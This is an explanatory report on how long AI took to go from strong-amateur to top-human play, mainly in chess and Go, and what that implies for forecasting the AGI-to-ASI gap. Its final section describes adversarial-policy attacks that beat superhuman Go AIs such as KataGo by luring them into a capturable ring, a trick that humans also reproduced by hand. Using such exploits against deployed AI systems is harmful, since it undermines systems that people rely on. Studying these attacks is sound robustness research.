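# Choosing historical precedents for the time from competent to superhuman AI

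## What gap are forecasters trying to estimate?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has overtaken people at a growing number of tasks. At most of the well-documented ones, it improved gradually, performing first like a beginner, then like a good amateur, and only later like the best humans. Forecasters who expect AI to match competent people across most mental work want to know how long it would then take to become better than anyone alive. One way to estimate this is to count the years AI took to go from competent to superhuman on tasks where it has finished, or nearly finished, making that progress. Chess and Go have long records, while poker, protein folding and language tests have more recent ones.

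Two estimates of how long AI takes to move up through the range of human ability differ by a factor of about twenty. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play, according to dates from the research group AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Language models took 29 months, from December 2022 to May 2025, to go from the scores of average people to those of experts on technical benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), according to General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*. Some of the difference arises because the chess figure ends above the highest rating any human has held, while the language figure ends at the level of PhD specialists, who are good at their subject but not the best in the world at it.

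The gap matters because it gives institutions time to learn from competent systems before superhuman ones exist. A hospital or a regulator can find out how an AI system fails while human experts can still check its work. Legislators could revise a law several times in twenty years but might not manage to pass it in one. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, ask whether society faces transformation over months or slow shifts over decades. They also suggest that human-level AI may bring only the first in a series of upheavals, in which case the pace after its arrival matters a great deal.

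### Where the count starts and stops

The *human range* at a task is the spread of skill between a human beginner and the best human. In chess, AI Impacts puts it between a rating of about 800 and Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882. *Strong amateur level* is the skill of a serious non-professional, which is well inside that range, at a rating of about 2000 in chess. *Top-human level* means skill equal to that of the best living human, and a *superhuman* system is reliably better than that person. Both depend on stated conditions, such as the time allowed per move. The *crossing time* is the number of years AI takes to get from strong amateur level to top-human level at a task.

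The word "reliably" matters because winning one match does not show that a machine is the stronger player overall. For this reason, AI Impacts dates superhuman chess later than 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew a similar line in their scale of AI levels, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces. The scale lists Deep Blue as "Virtuoso", meaning at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Its examples of the top level, "Superhuman", which means outperforming every human, include the later chess program Stockfish.

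The standard set by the best human also changes over time. Carlsen has called AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, his hero, and AI Impacts thinks the human record is probably higher than it would have been without machines to learn from. Genewein and colleagues note a similar problem for people in general, who become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve. Comparing a system with the best player alive at the time at least ties the standard to a date.

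Crossing time is the calendar time between the first competent system and the first superhuman one. AlphaZero passed every human level of chess within hours of self-play, but *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, an online discussion post, excludes such training runs because programs had already been playing at a low human level for decades. The post concedes that the leap by self-play may turn out to be the better guide to how fast a transformative system would cross. That worry is fair, but for institutional learning the relevant starting point is the appearance of the first competent system of any kind, since people could have begun to learn from it then.

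Most published figures start at beginner level, well below strong amateur. The table lists the figures that AI Impacts (2020) summarised, plus an estimate for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* from AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*.

| Task | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner | superhuman | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner | superhuman | over 30 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | beginner | superhuman | over 30 years |
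| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | beginner | high professional | about 20 years |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | untrained person | trained person | 3 years |
| *Jeopardy!* | lower champion | above world champion | 2 or 3 years |

The *Jeopardy!* figure is short at least partly because it covers only a small part of the human skill range. IBM's Watson system was already near champion level at the start of the measured period, and AI Impacts guesses that crossing the full range would have taken at least a decade.

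Beginner level is a poor starting point for the present purpose. The systems whose successors people worry about are competent already, so the years that machines spent as bad players are beside the point. Those years are also the worst documented. AI Impacts takes its starting date for chess, 1957, from a graph whose own sources it could not find. And moving the start makes a large difference to the answer. On the chess scale, 882 of the 2,082 points between 800 and 2882 lie above 2000. Had programs gained points at a constant rate, starting at strong amateur level would cut 49 years to about 21. (They need not have, and the actual dates have to come from the record.)

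Discussions of general AI often use a wider gap. Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Their artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform groups of tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. That interval starts below strong amateur level and ends far above the best individual. A system that only matched human experts across the board would fall between the two, so even a perfect estimate of crossing time would cover only part of the interval from AGI to ASI.

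An older argument concerns how wide the human range is. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that all humans occupy a narrow band of possible intelligence, with the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. Human brains are nearly identical compared with those of other animals, so on this view it should take little engineering effort to turn a mediocre mind into an excellent one, and AI would pass through the band quickly. AI Impacts responds that AI took decades to cross the human range in games, but also warns against reading much into human variation. Breaking a random part will often make a machine worse, but that is little evidence of how hard the machine is to improve. A range can therefore be wide in performance but take little development effort to cross, or the reverse. Crossing time reflects effort more closely, but imperfectly, because it also depends on how many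 people work on a task and how much they spend.

### Two scales of skill

Chess players measure skill with the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a lead of 200 points the exponent is −0.5, the power of ten comes to about 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. The stronger player should collect about 76 points from 100 games. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, gives the same value in its official conversion table. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten, so a strong amateur with a rating of 2000 who played 100 games against Carlsen at his peak, 882 points higher, should expect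 to score less than one point in total. In practice weaker players do somewhat better than the formula predicts.

FIDE describes the rating scale as arbitrary, and the formula doesn't imply that a 200-point gain takes programmers as much work near the top as near the bottom. Ratings are also comparable only within the pool of players who produced them. A program's rating from games against other programs can't be compared with a grandmaster's until enough games between programs and people connect the two pools.

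The *standard deviation (SD) of human skill* measures a performance against the spread among people who do the task, so it can be used where there are no Elo ratings, as in protein folding and bar exams. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the example of a profession of two million people whose skill follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The median member, at 0 SD, is at rank 1,000,000. One SD above the median is the 84th percentile, or about rank 300,000. Two SD is the 98th percentile and about rank 50,000, three SD is the 99.9th and about rank 2,700, and four SD is rank 63. Five SD is just above the best person in the profession.

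Percentiles hide how much room remains at the top. The 99th percentile, where the "Virtuoso" level begins, is about 2.3 SD above the median, which leaves some 2.7 SD between it and the best of two million. A system that has just entered the top one per cent of such a field is, in this unit, less than halfway from the median to the best. These ranks follow from the assumption of a normal curve, and that assumption is least secure at the extremes, where there are few people to check it against. The choice of population matters too: a player with a rating of 2000 is far above average among everyone who knows the rules of chess and below average among titled players. (Elo's own calculations contain an SD of 200 points, but that one describes how much a single player's performance varies from game to game.)

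### The outside view

Using the number of years past cases took to estimate a new one is a form of *reference class forecasting*. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who invented the idea with Amos Tversky, traced it to a failure of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls that after about a year of Friday meetings he asked everyone to write down how much longer the draft would take, and the guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, a dean of education and the team's expert on curricula, how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. Fox realised that about 40 per cent of them had never finished, and he could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the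 present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took another eight years to finish the book, which the schools never used.

Fox had made both forecasts without connecting them. He based the first on the *inside view*, the details of the project in front of him, such as how many chapters were written and how many remained. He based the second on the *outside view*, which sets those details aside and looks at what happened to similar projects. Kahneman says that the second forecast was surely close by luck, and that its accuracy proves nothing by itself. He argues for the outside view because a well-chosen class of similar projects shows roughly where the answer lies. The forecaster can then adjust for what is special about the case, as Fox did when he placed the team below average.

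Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned this into a procedure for transport planners with three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of similar past projects, broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new project in that distribution to get its most likely outcome.

For AI, the class would consist of *precedents*, past cases of AI moving through the human range at a task, and the outcome would be the crossing time. The second step is already difficult because a forecaster of AI has only a handful of tasks with usable dates, whereas Flyvbjerg could draw on cost records covering 70 years of infrastructure projects. The counterparts to Fox's 40 per cent are tasks at which AI has passed strong amateur level but has not yet reached the best humans. We know only a minimum crossing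 time for these *unfinished cases*, and a forecaster who leaves them out will tend to underestimate the gap.

The inside view starts from AI's rate of progress instead of from precedents. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains in hardware (1.5 times), spending (2.5 times) and algorithms (3 times) to get roughly tenfold yearly growth in *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Redwood Research guesses, with "huge error bars", that each tenfold increase adds about 1.2 standard deviations (SD) of skill. Together, these figures imply that AI would go from the median of a large profession to the level of its best member in a little over four years. Both figures are uncertain, and the Redwood essay cites the longer duration of past crossings as a reason to suspect that the SD model runs too fast near the top of the human range, so the inside view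 already draws on the precedents.

Flyvbjerg concedes that an outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any on record, and that a reference class is harder to choose when the technology is new and unfamiliar. Both warnings apply to general AI. The precedents are as different as chess and language models, so a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing a class to suit it. It is therefore important to establish what happened in each case before deciding how much weight to give it.

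## How long did chess programs take?

Chess programs reached strong amateur level in 1979. It took another 18 years for a program to beat the world champion in a match, and 27 years from 1979 for one to pass the highest human rating. The starting date is fairly certain because programs entered ordinary tournaments and the US Chess Federation rated them the same way it rated people. The finishing dates are less certain because, by the time programs came near the best humans, most of their ratings came from games against one another.

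### From beginner to world champion

Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 was the first to play complete games on a computer. It ran on a machine that carried out 42,000 instructions a second, and it took eight minutes over each move (Internet Chess Club, 2025). The program's usual rating of about 800 is little better than a guess, because it comes from a graph that the roboticist Hans Moravec published without sources. The 1957 starting date comes from the same graph. A graph by the computer scientist L. Stephen Coles puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950, several years before any computer could play a full game. AI Impacts used Moravec's graph because he seemed more reliable than Coles.

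Firmer evidence begins in 1967, when Mac Hack VI, by the MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt, became the first program to play in a human tournament. Accounts of its rating differ. Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* gives 1400, while Newborn (2020), in *Pitting Computers Against Each Other . . . in Chess*, puts it at around 1600. According to Jonathan Schaeffer's history for ChessBase, Greenblatt remembered an official rating of 1523 and a performance rating of 1820 in its best tournament. All but the 1820 figure are close to 1500, the level of an average tournament player.

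The strongest chess programs of the 1970s were Northwestern University's Chess 4.0 and its successors. By 1975 the best programs were playing at 1800 to 2000, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. In February 1977 Chess 4.5 won the Minnesota Open with five wins and a loss, and Wall (2020), in *CHESS x.x Chess Program*, gives its performance rating there as 2271. That rating is based on only those six games. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, say that the Northwestern series passed 2000 in 1979, so 1979 is the better starting date.

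The next machine was Belle, which Ken Thompson built at Bell Laboratories around special chess circuits. It was the first machine to pass 2200, the American threshold for a master. Hsu and colleagues date this to 1983, and a photograph caption at the Computer History Museum dates it to 1982. Dana Mackenzie, who played against Belle in February 1983, says it had recently become a master, so the two dates may be only months apart. The master's certificate required at least 24 rated games, according to a reply in the forum thread *Question about Program called Belle*, so this rating is better supported than the Minnesota result.

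In January 1988 a journalist asked the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied, "No way." Ten months later Deep Thought, a machine that Hsu and other graduate students had designed at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen and tied for first place in a major tournament. Its official rating rose to 2551, according to Chess Programming Wiki. By 1990 it had scored 50 per cent in ten tournament games against grandmasters, although Kasparov had beaten it easily in a two-game match. Hsu and colleagues expected a successor a thousand times faster to start playing in 1992, and thought it might well be stronger than any human. They were too optimistic by several years. IBM's Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 and beat him by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. Kasparov's rating was then 2795, according to Stafford's *Superhuman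 intelligence already exists*.

The later finishing date, 2006, comes from the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on the list that year, above Kasparov's highest rating of 2851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, an online analysis of the same list, gives 2005 as the year Shredder 9 passed human level.

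| Year | Program | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | a graph without sources |
| 1967 | Mac Hack VI | 1400 to 1600 | about six human tournaments |
| 1977 | Chess 4.5 | 2271 | one tournament of six games |
| 1979 | Chess 4.x | 2000 | games against people |
| 1983 | Belle | 2200 or more | at least 24 games against people |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2551 | games against people |
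| 1997 | Deep Blue | none | six games against Kasparov |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | games against other programs |

### The crossing time

Three starting levels and two finishing dates give six answers, in years:

| Start | To Deep Blue's win (1997) | To Rybka's rating (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 (1975) | 22 | 31 |
| 2000 (1979) | 18 | 27 |
| 2200 (1983) | 14 | 23 |

AI Impacts' 49 years run from 1957 to 2006. Starting the count when programs reached a rating of 2000 removes the first 22 years and leaves 27. A constant rate of progress would have given 21 years, but programs improved more slowly once they were good. On these dates, they gained about 55 points a year up to 2000 and about 33 a year from there to 2902.

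Some of that slowdown comes from comparing different kinds of machine. Chess 4.x ran on a mainframe and Belle had custom circuits, whereas Rybka ran on an ordinary personal computer. When the Swedish list began in 1984, the best machine on it was rated 1631, far below Belle. Thompson wrote in May 1990, in the preface to *ComputerChess History*, that store-bought machines had reached master level. They therefore took at least 16 years to go from master level to Rybka's rating. The best available hardware took 14 years to go from master level to Deep Blue's win. Those figures are close, which suggests that the 23 years in the table overstate the gap because they start with a custom-built machine and end with a home computer.

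### Search, speed and software

All the leading programs in this record chose moves by looking ahead. Each program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on to some depth, measured in *plies* (one ply is a move by one side). A formula called an evaluation function then scores each final position, mainly by counting the pieces and judging where they stand. The program works backwards from these scores to pick its best move, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. This method, called *minimax*, takes a lot of computation because a typical position has about 38 legal moves, so each extra ply multiplies the work by about 38.

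*Alpha-beta pruning* gives the same answer with much less work. Suppose the program has established that its first move leads to an even game at worst. It then looks at a second move and finds that one of the opponent's replies wins a knight. Other replies might be even more damaging, but the program doesn't need to check them, because the second move is already worse than the first. Each cut removes a whole branch of the tree, and Hsu and colleagues say that this reduces the growth per ply from a factor of 38 to about six.

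The cuts come sooner if the program looks at good moves first. Programmers achieved this in the 1970s with *iterative deepening*, in which a program searches one ply deep, then two, then three, and uses each search to order the moves for the next. Monroe Newborn, who helped found the computer championships, credited this idea with lifting programs from the lower end of the 1800–2000 class to almost master level within a year or two.

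Faster computers allowed deeper search. Thompson measured the effect by playing matches between versions of Belle that differed only in search depth. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that each extra ply was worth about 200 points at ratings between 1400 and 2000, and less at higher ratings. If each extra ply requires six times the speed, 200 points per ply is about 77 points per doubling of speed. For the much stronger engines of the 2000s, Grace gives 30 to 60 points per doubling of hardware.

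These diminishing returns help to explain why the last stage took longer than Hsu's team expected. A thousandfold increase in speed lets a program search nearly four plies deeper. If each ply had added 200 rating points, that increase would have taken Deep Thought from about 2550 to above 3300. Deep Blue was hundreds of times faster than Deep Thought, and it won its match against a player rated 2795 by a single point.

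Grace estimates that programs improved by about 50 points a year over four decades and that hardware accounted for roughly half of this. Estimates of hardware's share are "very noisy" because programs and computers usually improved together. David Levy and Newborn tried to explain the whole rise between 1978 and 1989 by greater search depth, but Grace finds this implausible because it would leave almost no role for better software.

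Hitech, another Carnegie Mellon machine from those years, supports Grace's doubt. Its rating rose from 2150 in 1985 to 2413 in 1990 with no increase in hardware speed, as its designer Hans Berliner pointed out in an online exchange (Berliner and Hsu, 1990). That is about 53 points a year from software alone, as much as Grace's average for hardware and software together. Berliner was arguing against the rival Deep Thought team, and a new program has obvious faults to correct, so Hitech probably improved faster than chess software in general.

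Later tests could separate the effects of faster hardware and better software because old programs still run on new computers. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, a leading free engine. Affordable processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish over that period, but the old version needed 32 times as much computation to play as well as the new one. The eightfold speedup raised the old version's rating by 189 points, which is half the gap between the versions on a public rating list and 30 per cent of the larger gap when they play only each other.

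*Measuring hardware overhang* finds that a recent version of Stockfish running on a 1994 personal computer would match Deep Blue. Hardware good enough for top-human chess was therefore on sale three years before Kasparov lost, but nobody had written the program. Programmers might not have been able to write it then, because they have tuned Stockfish through enormous numbers of test games on modern machines. Some of what looks like better software depends on faster hardware in this way.

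The time taken also depends on spending. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), a study of computing power in chess and four other fields, finds that designers paid to increase their computing power faster than hardware itself improved. Chess programs might have taken longer if IBM had been less willing to pay for a special machine.

### Disagreement over the finish

Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three against Kasparov in 1997. By the Elo formula, a score of 3½ out of 6 implies a lead of about 58 points, but results vary so much over six games that Deep Blue could have been anywhere from about 150 points weaker than Kasparov to 300 points stronger. Had Kasparov won the last game instead of losing it, he would have won the match by the same margin. Ratings based on a few games can be far off. Deep Thought's performance rating in the 1988 tournament, for example, was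 2745, nearly 200 points above its official rating. IBM retired Deep Blue after the match, so there were no further games from which to estimate its strength. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the 1997 match as the point at which chess programs became superhuman, while AI Impacts' page on the human range uses 2006 instead.

Rybka's rating is based on far more games, but they were against other programs rather than people. The Swedish testers had to adjust their scale from time to time to keep it in line with human ratings. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* page, they lowered it by about 180 points between 1985 and 1989, and by another 100 in 2000 because the top programs looked too strong compared with people. Rybka's rating was 51 points above Kasparov's best. If the scale was still 100 points too high in 2006, Rybka was 49 points below Kasparov's best, a gap of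 about one year of progress at the usual rate.

*How Should SSDF Recalibrate* (Tomic, 2000) gives a reason to suspect an error in that direction. It argues that a list of this kind exaggerates the differences between programs because the programs had similar strengths, such as short-range tactics, and similar weaknesses, such as long-term strategy. A program that was slightly better at tactics would beat its rivals more often than its advantage over human players would warrant. The list would then rate the strongest programs too high and the weakest too low.

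Matches against people limit how large the error can be. Three matches between leading players and programs on commercially available computers were drawn in 2002 and 2003. Programs on desktop computers then won clearly in 2005 and again in 2006, the second time against the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. These results suggest that ordinary computers matched the best humans around 2002 and were reliably better by about 2006. A custom machine with Deep Blue's budget would presumably have done so sooner. 1997 is therefore a reasonable, if slightly early, date for reaching top-human level, which requires only equality. The 27-year figure is better read as the time to superhuman play on a computer that anyone could buy.

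All of these dates are for play under tournament conditions. Programs on the Swedish list have two hours for the first 40 moves, an average of three minutes a move (*The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12*, 2020). At faster speeds, programs were competitive much earlier. In 1977 Chess 4.5 split four games with Levy, an international master, at blitz, where players have only minutes for the whole game.

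Humans stayed ahead of programs for longer in slower games. Correspondence players have days for each move, so they could follow a few promising lines to great depth and check for the tactical mistakes that lost them games at the board. Programs gained less from the extra time. Three days is 1,440 times as long as three minutes, but it lets a program search only about four plies deeper, because each ply multiplies the work by six. The best correspondence players probably stayed ahead for some time after 1997, though nobody has dated the change well. If unhurried analysis is the fairer test of chess skill, the crossing time would be some years longer.

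### Beyond the best humans

By July 2020 the top engine on the Swedish list had a rating of 3558. *The SSDF Rating List 2020-07-11* (2020) draws on 153,481 games by 391 computers, so chance plays little part in the order of the programs. Newborn says there is "no contest" between people and the best programs, but the size of the gap is harder to state. Taken literally, a lead of 676 points over Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882 means that Carlsen at his peak would score about two points in a hundred games against the top engine. Schaeffer, marking fifty years since the first computer championship in 1970, put the best programs at almost 4000, some 400 points higher than the Swedish figure. Ratings from separate groups of engines can differ by that much because the groups no longer include human players.

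Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate as they passed the human record. The top rating on the Swedish list rose by 656 points between 2006 and 2020, or about 47 a year, compared with Grace's long-run average of 50. In 2008 it jumped by about four years' worth of normal progress, when the testers moved to faster computers and a much stronger version of Rybka took the lead.

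## How long did Go programs take?

Go programs took five or six years to get from strong amateur level to top-human level, compared with 18 to 27 years for chess programs. Before that, Go programs had played badly for decades. Progress was fast at the end because AlphaGo, which DeepMind announced in January 2016, was several ranks stronger than any earlier program.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Each tries to surround more territory than the other and can capture the other's stones by enclosing them.

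### Ranks and handicaps

Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. *Human vs. Computer Go* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2016) equates each amateur rank with about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places on the board before the game starts. The gaps between professional ranks are much smaller.

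Handicaps make it possible to rate programs that were far too weak to play professionals on equal terms. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* converts match results to a single scale, on which a professional 9 dan equals an amateur 9 dan and each lower professional rank is a third of a stone weaker. A handicap of *n* stones counts as *n* − ½, so a program that beats a professional 9 dan with four handicap stones has played at about 9 − 3½ = 5½ dan. The method is rough because it assumes that a stone is worth the same at every level, and because many matches consisted of a single game.

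### From beginner to world number one

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. Grace (2020), in the AI Impacts page *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, could not establish how well it played. Grace puts programs above human beginners by 1987, based mainly on informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote a leading program, The Many Faces of Go. Fotland warned that the early data are poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments, so the starting date for Go is about as uncertain as the one for chess.

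Later matches, which computer-go.info lists by date, give a firmer record:

| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Program's result | Implied level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1997 | Handtalk | three trainees, about 6 dan amateur | 11 stones | won 2 of 3 | about 6 kyu |
| July 2010 | MoGoTW | Catalin Taranu, professional 5 dan | 7 stones | won | about 1 dan |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, professional 6 dan | 5 stones | won | about 3½ dan |
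| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, professional 9 dan | 4 stones | won | about 5½ dan |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, professional 2 dan | none | won 5–0 | above 6½ dan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, professional 9 dan | none | won 4–1 | 9 dan or more |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo | Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | none | won 3–0 | 9 dan or more |

Zen, the strongest program before AlphaGo, reached about 5 dan amateur in 2011, which made it better than the vast majority of hobbyists. The handicap games suggest a slightly later date, but 2011 is a reasonable year for strong amateur level. A 5 dan perhaps ranks higher among amateurs than a chess player rated 2000, since the weakest professionals are little more than one stone better. The choice of starting level matters less than it did in chess because Go programs were improving so fast. Starting at 1 dan, in 2010, would add only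 a year.

The arrival of superhuman Go programs could be dated to 2016 or 2017. After the Lee Sedol match, a ranking by the Go programmer Rémi Coulom gave AlphaGo an Elo rating of 3590, behind Ke Jie at 3624 and ahead of Lee Sedol at 3525. At those ratings, AlphaGo should have scored about 45 per cent against Ke Jie. AlphaGo's rating was based on very few games, and Lee and colleagues report an estimate that people play one or two levels below their usual strength when they first meet a new program, because they use some moves to test it.

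Grace chooses 2017. Three wins against Ke Jie did not prove that AlphaGo was the stronger player, but in October of that year DeepMind revealed AlphaGo Zero, which had won 89 games out of 100 against the version that played the match. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 363 points. AlphaGo Zero would therefore have been better than Ke Jie if the earlier version, which beat him in all three games, could win more than 11 per cent of its games against him.

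The crossing time is thus five years if it ends at the Lee Sedol match, or six if it ends at the Ke Jie match. AI Impacts' figure of more than 30 years is longer because it starts at beginner level, and programs spent about 24 of those years below 5 dan. Progress in Go sped up once programs were good, whereas in chess it slowed.

AlphaGo's rivals were not far behind. In February 2016, Zen needed four handicap stones to beat a professional 8 dan. By July it had beaten a 9 dan with two stones, and later that year it won a game against another 9 dan with no handicap, though it lost the match 2–1. In July 2017, Zen and a Taiwanese program, CGI, each won both of their even games against Chun-Hsun Chou, a professional 9 dan. If DeepMind had never worked on Go and someone else had found the same methods, going from competent to superhuman might have taken a year or two longer.

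### Playouts, networks and self-play

The search method used by chess programs worked badly in Go, where a player often has hundreds of legal moves and nobody could write a good formula for judging a position. According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little to improve Go programs from about 2000 to 2006.

*Monte Carlo tree search*, which programmers first applied successfully to Go in 2006, avoids the need for a formula by playing games out to the end. To choose a move, the program repeats four steps:

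1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves it has already examined, favouring those with good results and those it has seldom tried.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in its search tree, it adds that position.
3. It plays the rest of the game with random or nearly random moves. This is a *playout*, and the rules decide who won it.
4. It adds the result to the record of every move on the path.

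Averaging the results of thousands of random games gives a fairly good estimate of how strong a position is, although a single game is almost no evidence. The program gradually devotes most of its trials to good moves, then plays the move it has tried most often. Many of these games can run at once, so extra processors became useful again.

Programmers then improved how their programs chose which moves to try. From 2007 the programs learned common move patterns from expert games. In December 2014 two teams independently used deep neural networks to predict the expert's next move. Clark and Storkey's network was right 41 to 44 per cent of the time, and DeepMind's, which appeared ten days later, was right 55 per cent of the time.

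*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains that AlphaGo combined the search with two kinds of network. A *policy network* estimates which moves a strong player would consider, and a *value network* estimates the chance of winning from a given position. The policy network reduces the breadth of the search and the value network reduces its depth, according to the *AlphaGo tutorial slides*.

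Training took about four weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). The policy network spent three weeks learning to imitate experts from 30 million positions. A copy of it then played games for a day, learning to win rather than imitate. The value network trained for a week on another 30 million positions, taken from that copy's games. Even without search, the networks played about as well as the best Monte Carlo programs.

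AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and learned from *self-play* alone. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes the same kind of training in KataGo, a later program that anyone can download. A single network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A tree search uses those estimates to find better moves than the network suggests by itself, and the program plays both sides of a game using the moves it finds. Training then adjusts the network to bring its suggestions closer to the search's moves and its estimates closer to the actual result. The next round of games starts from a slightly better network. AlphaZero used this procedure for chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go.

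### Was AlphaGo a jump?

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had expected it to take at least another decade for a program to beat a professional. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing on the day DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, judged that it came at least ten years ahead of the trend in computer Go. He argued that it disproved the idea that AI always improves smoothly, and saw it as a sign that there might be little time left before much more powerful systems.

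Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replied within weeks that AlphaGo was impressive but less sudden than it looked, because DeepMind had used far more hardware, data and staff than anyone before it. AlphaGo ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs for the Fan Hui match, while other leading programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops. (Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* gives about the same computing power for the later match but also cites a report of 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs.) In DeepMind's tests, more hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2200, an amateur level, to well over 3000. Brundage extrapolated from those results to five minutes of thinking per move and estimated a rating of around 3500, roughly Lee Sedol's strength, with no change to the program.

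Most of the difference came from AlphaGo's networks rather than the hardware it used in matches. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against Zen, Crazy Stone and other programs, and its rating was 2890, compared with 3140 for the version spread over many machines. DeepMind's computing power mattered more for training the networks than for playing the matches. Lee and colleagues estimate that a team with four GPUs would have needed about a year to train them and another 80 months to generate the self-play games.

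Whether AlphaGo was a jump or a continuation of earlier progress depends on which years count as the trend. Grace's 2013 survey of algorithms found that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, with around half of that due to hardware. But Zen beat a professional 9 dan with a four-stone handicap in March 2012, and the best programs still needed four stones against top professionals in the autumn of 2015. AlphaGo was a very large jump from those flat years, but it was close to the longer trend, since going from 5½ dan in March 2012 to 9 dan in March 2016 is 3½ stones in four years. At one stone a year, programs would have closed the remaining gap three or four years after 2015, so an estimate of ten years was too long even without AlphaGo.

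At least one forecast was only a year too early. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend of the time and predicted superhuman Go in four years. Other programs also showed signs of progress just before DeepMind's announcement. Facebook's DarkForest, which used neural networks, had gained two or three ranks in a few months. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly held a 7 dan rank on a Go server, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. Brundage concluded that nobody could say whether AlphaGo beat a trend properly adjusted for effort, because hardly anyone was modelling such trends.

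AlphaGo most plausibly brought several years of progress at once, after a period in which programs had fallen behind their own trend. That is still evidence against the view that AI improves smoothly from month to month. Measured only by match results, the best program went in about five months from needing a four-stone handicap against top professionals to beating one of them in an even game.

Late investment probably made the jump larger. Until large companies got involved, small teams did most of the work on Go, and there was little commercial reason to build a champion. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of notes on a personal wiki, raises the possibility that there would have been no jump if there had been an economic incentive to build strong programs earlier. Larger teams might have reached 5 dan well before 2011 and taken longer to get from there to the top, in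 which case the five years partly reflect how late the investment came.

### Defeats by weak players

AlphaGo's successors have a weakness that ordinary games did not reveal. Wang and colleagues trained a program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. It learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Its training took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games when KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best humans.

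The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. Most human players would see the danger, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until just before the capture, often until one move before. More search helps only partly. When KataGo examined ten million positions for each move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

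People can use the trick too. One of the team, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The same player also won after giving the program nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Others have repeated the attack by hand against several leading programs, including Leela Zero and Tencent's FineArt.

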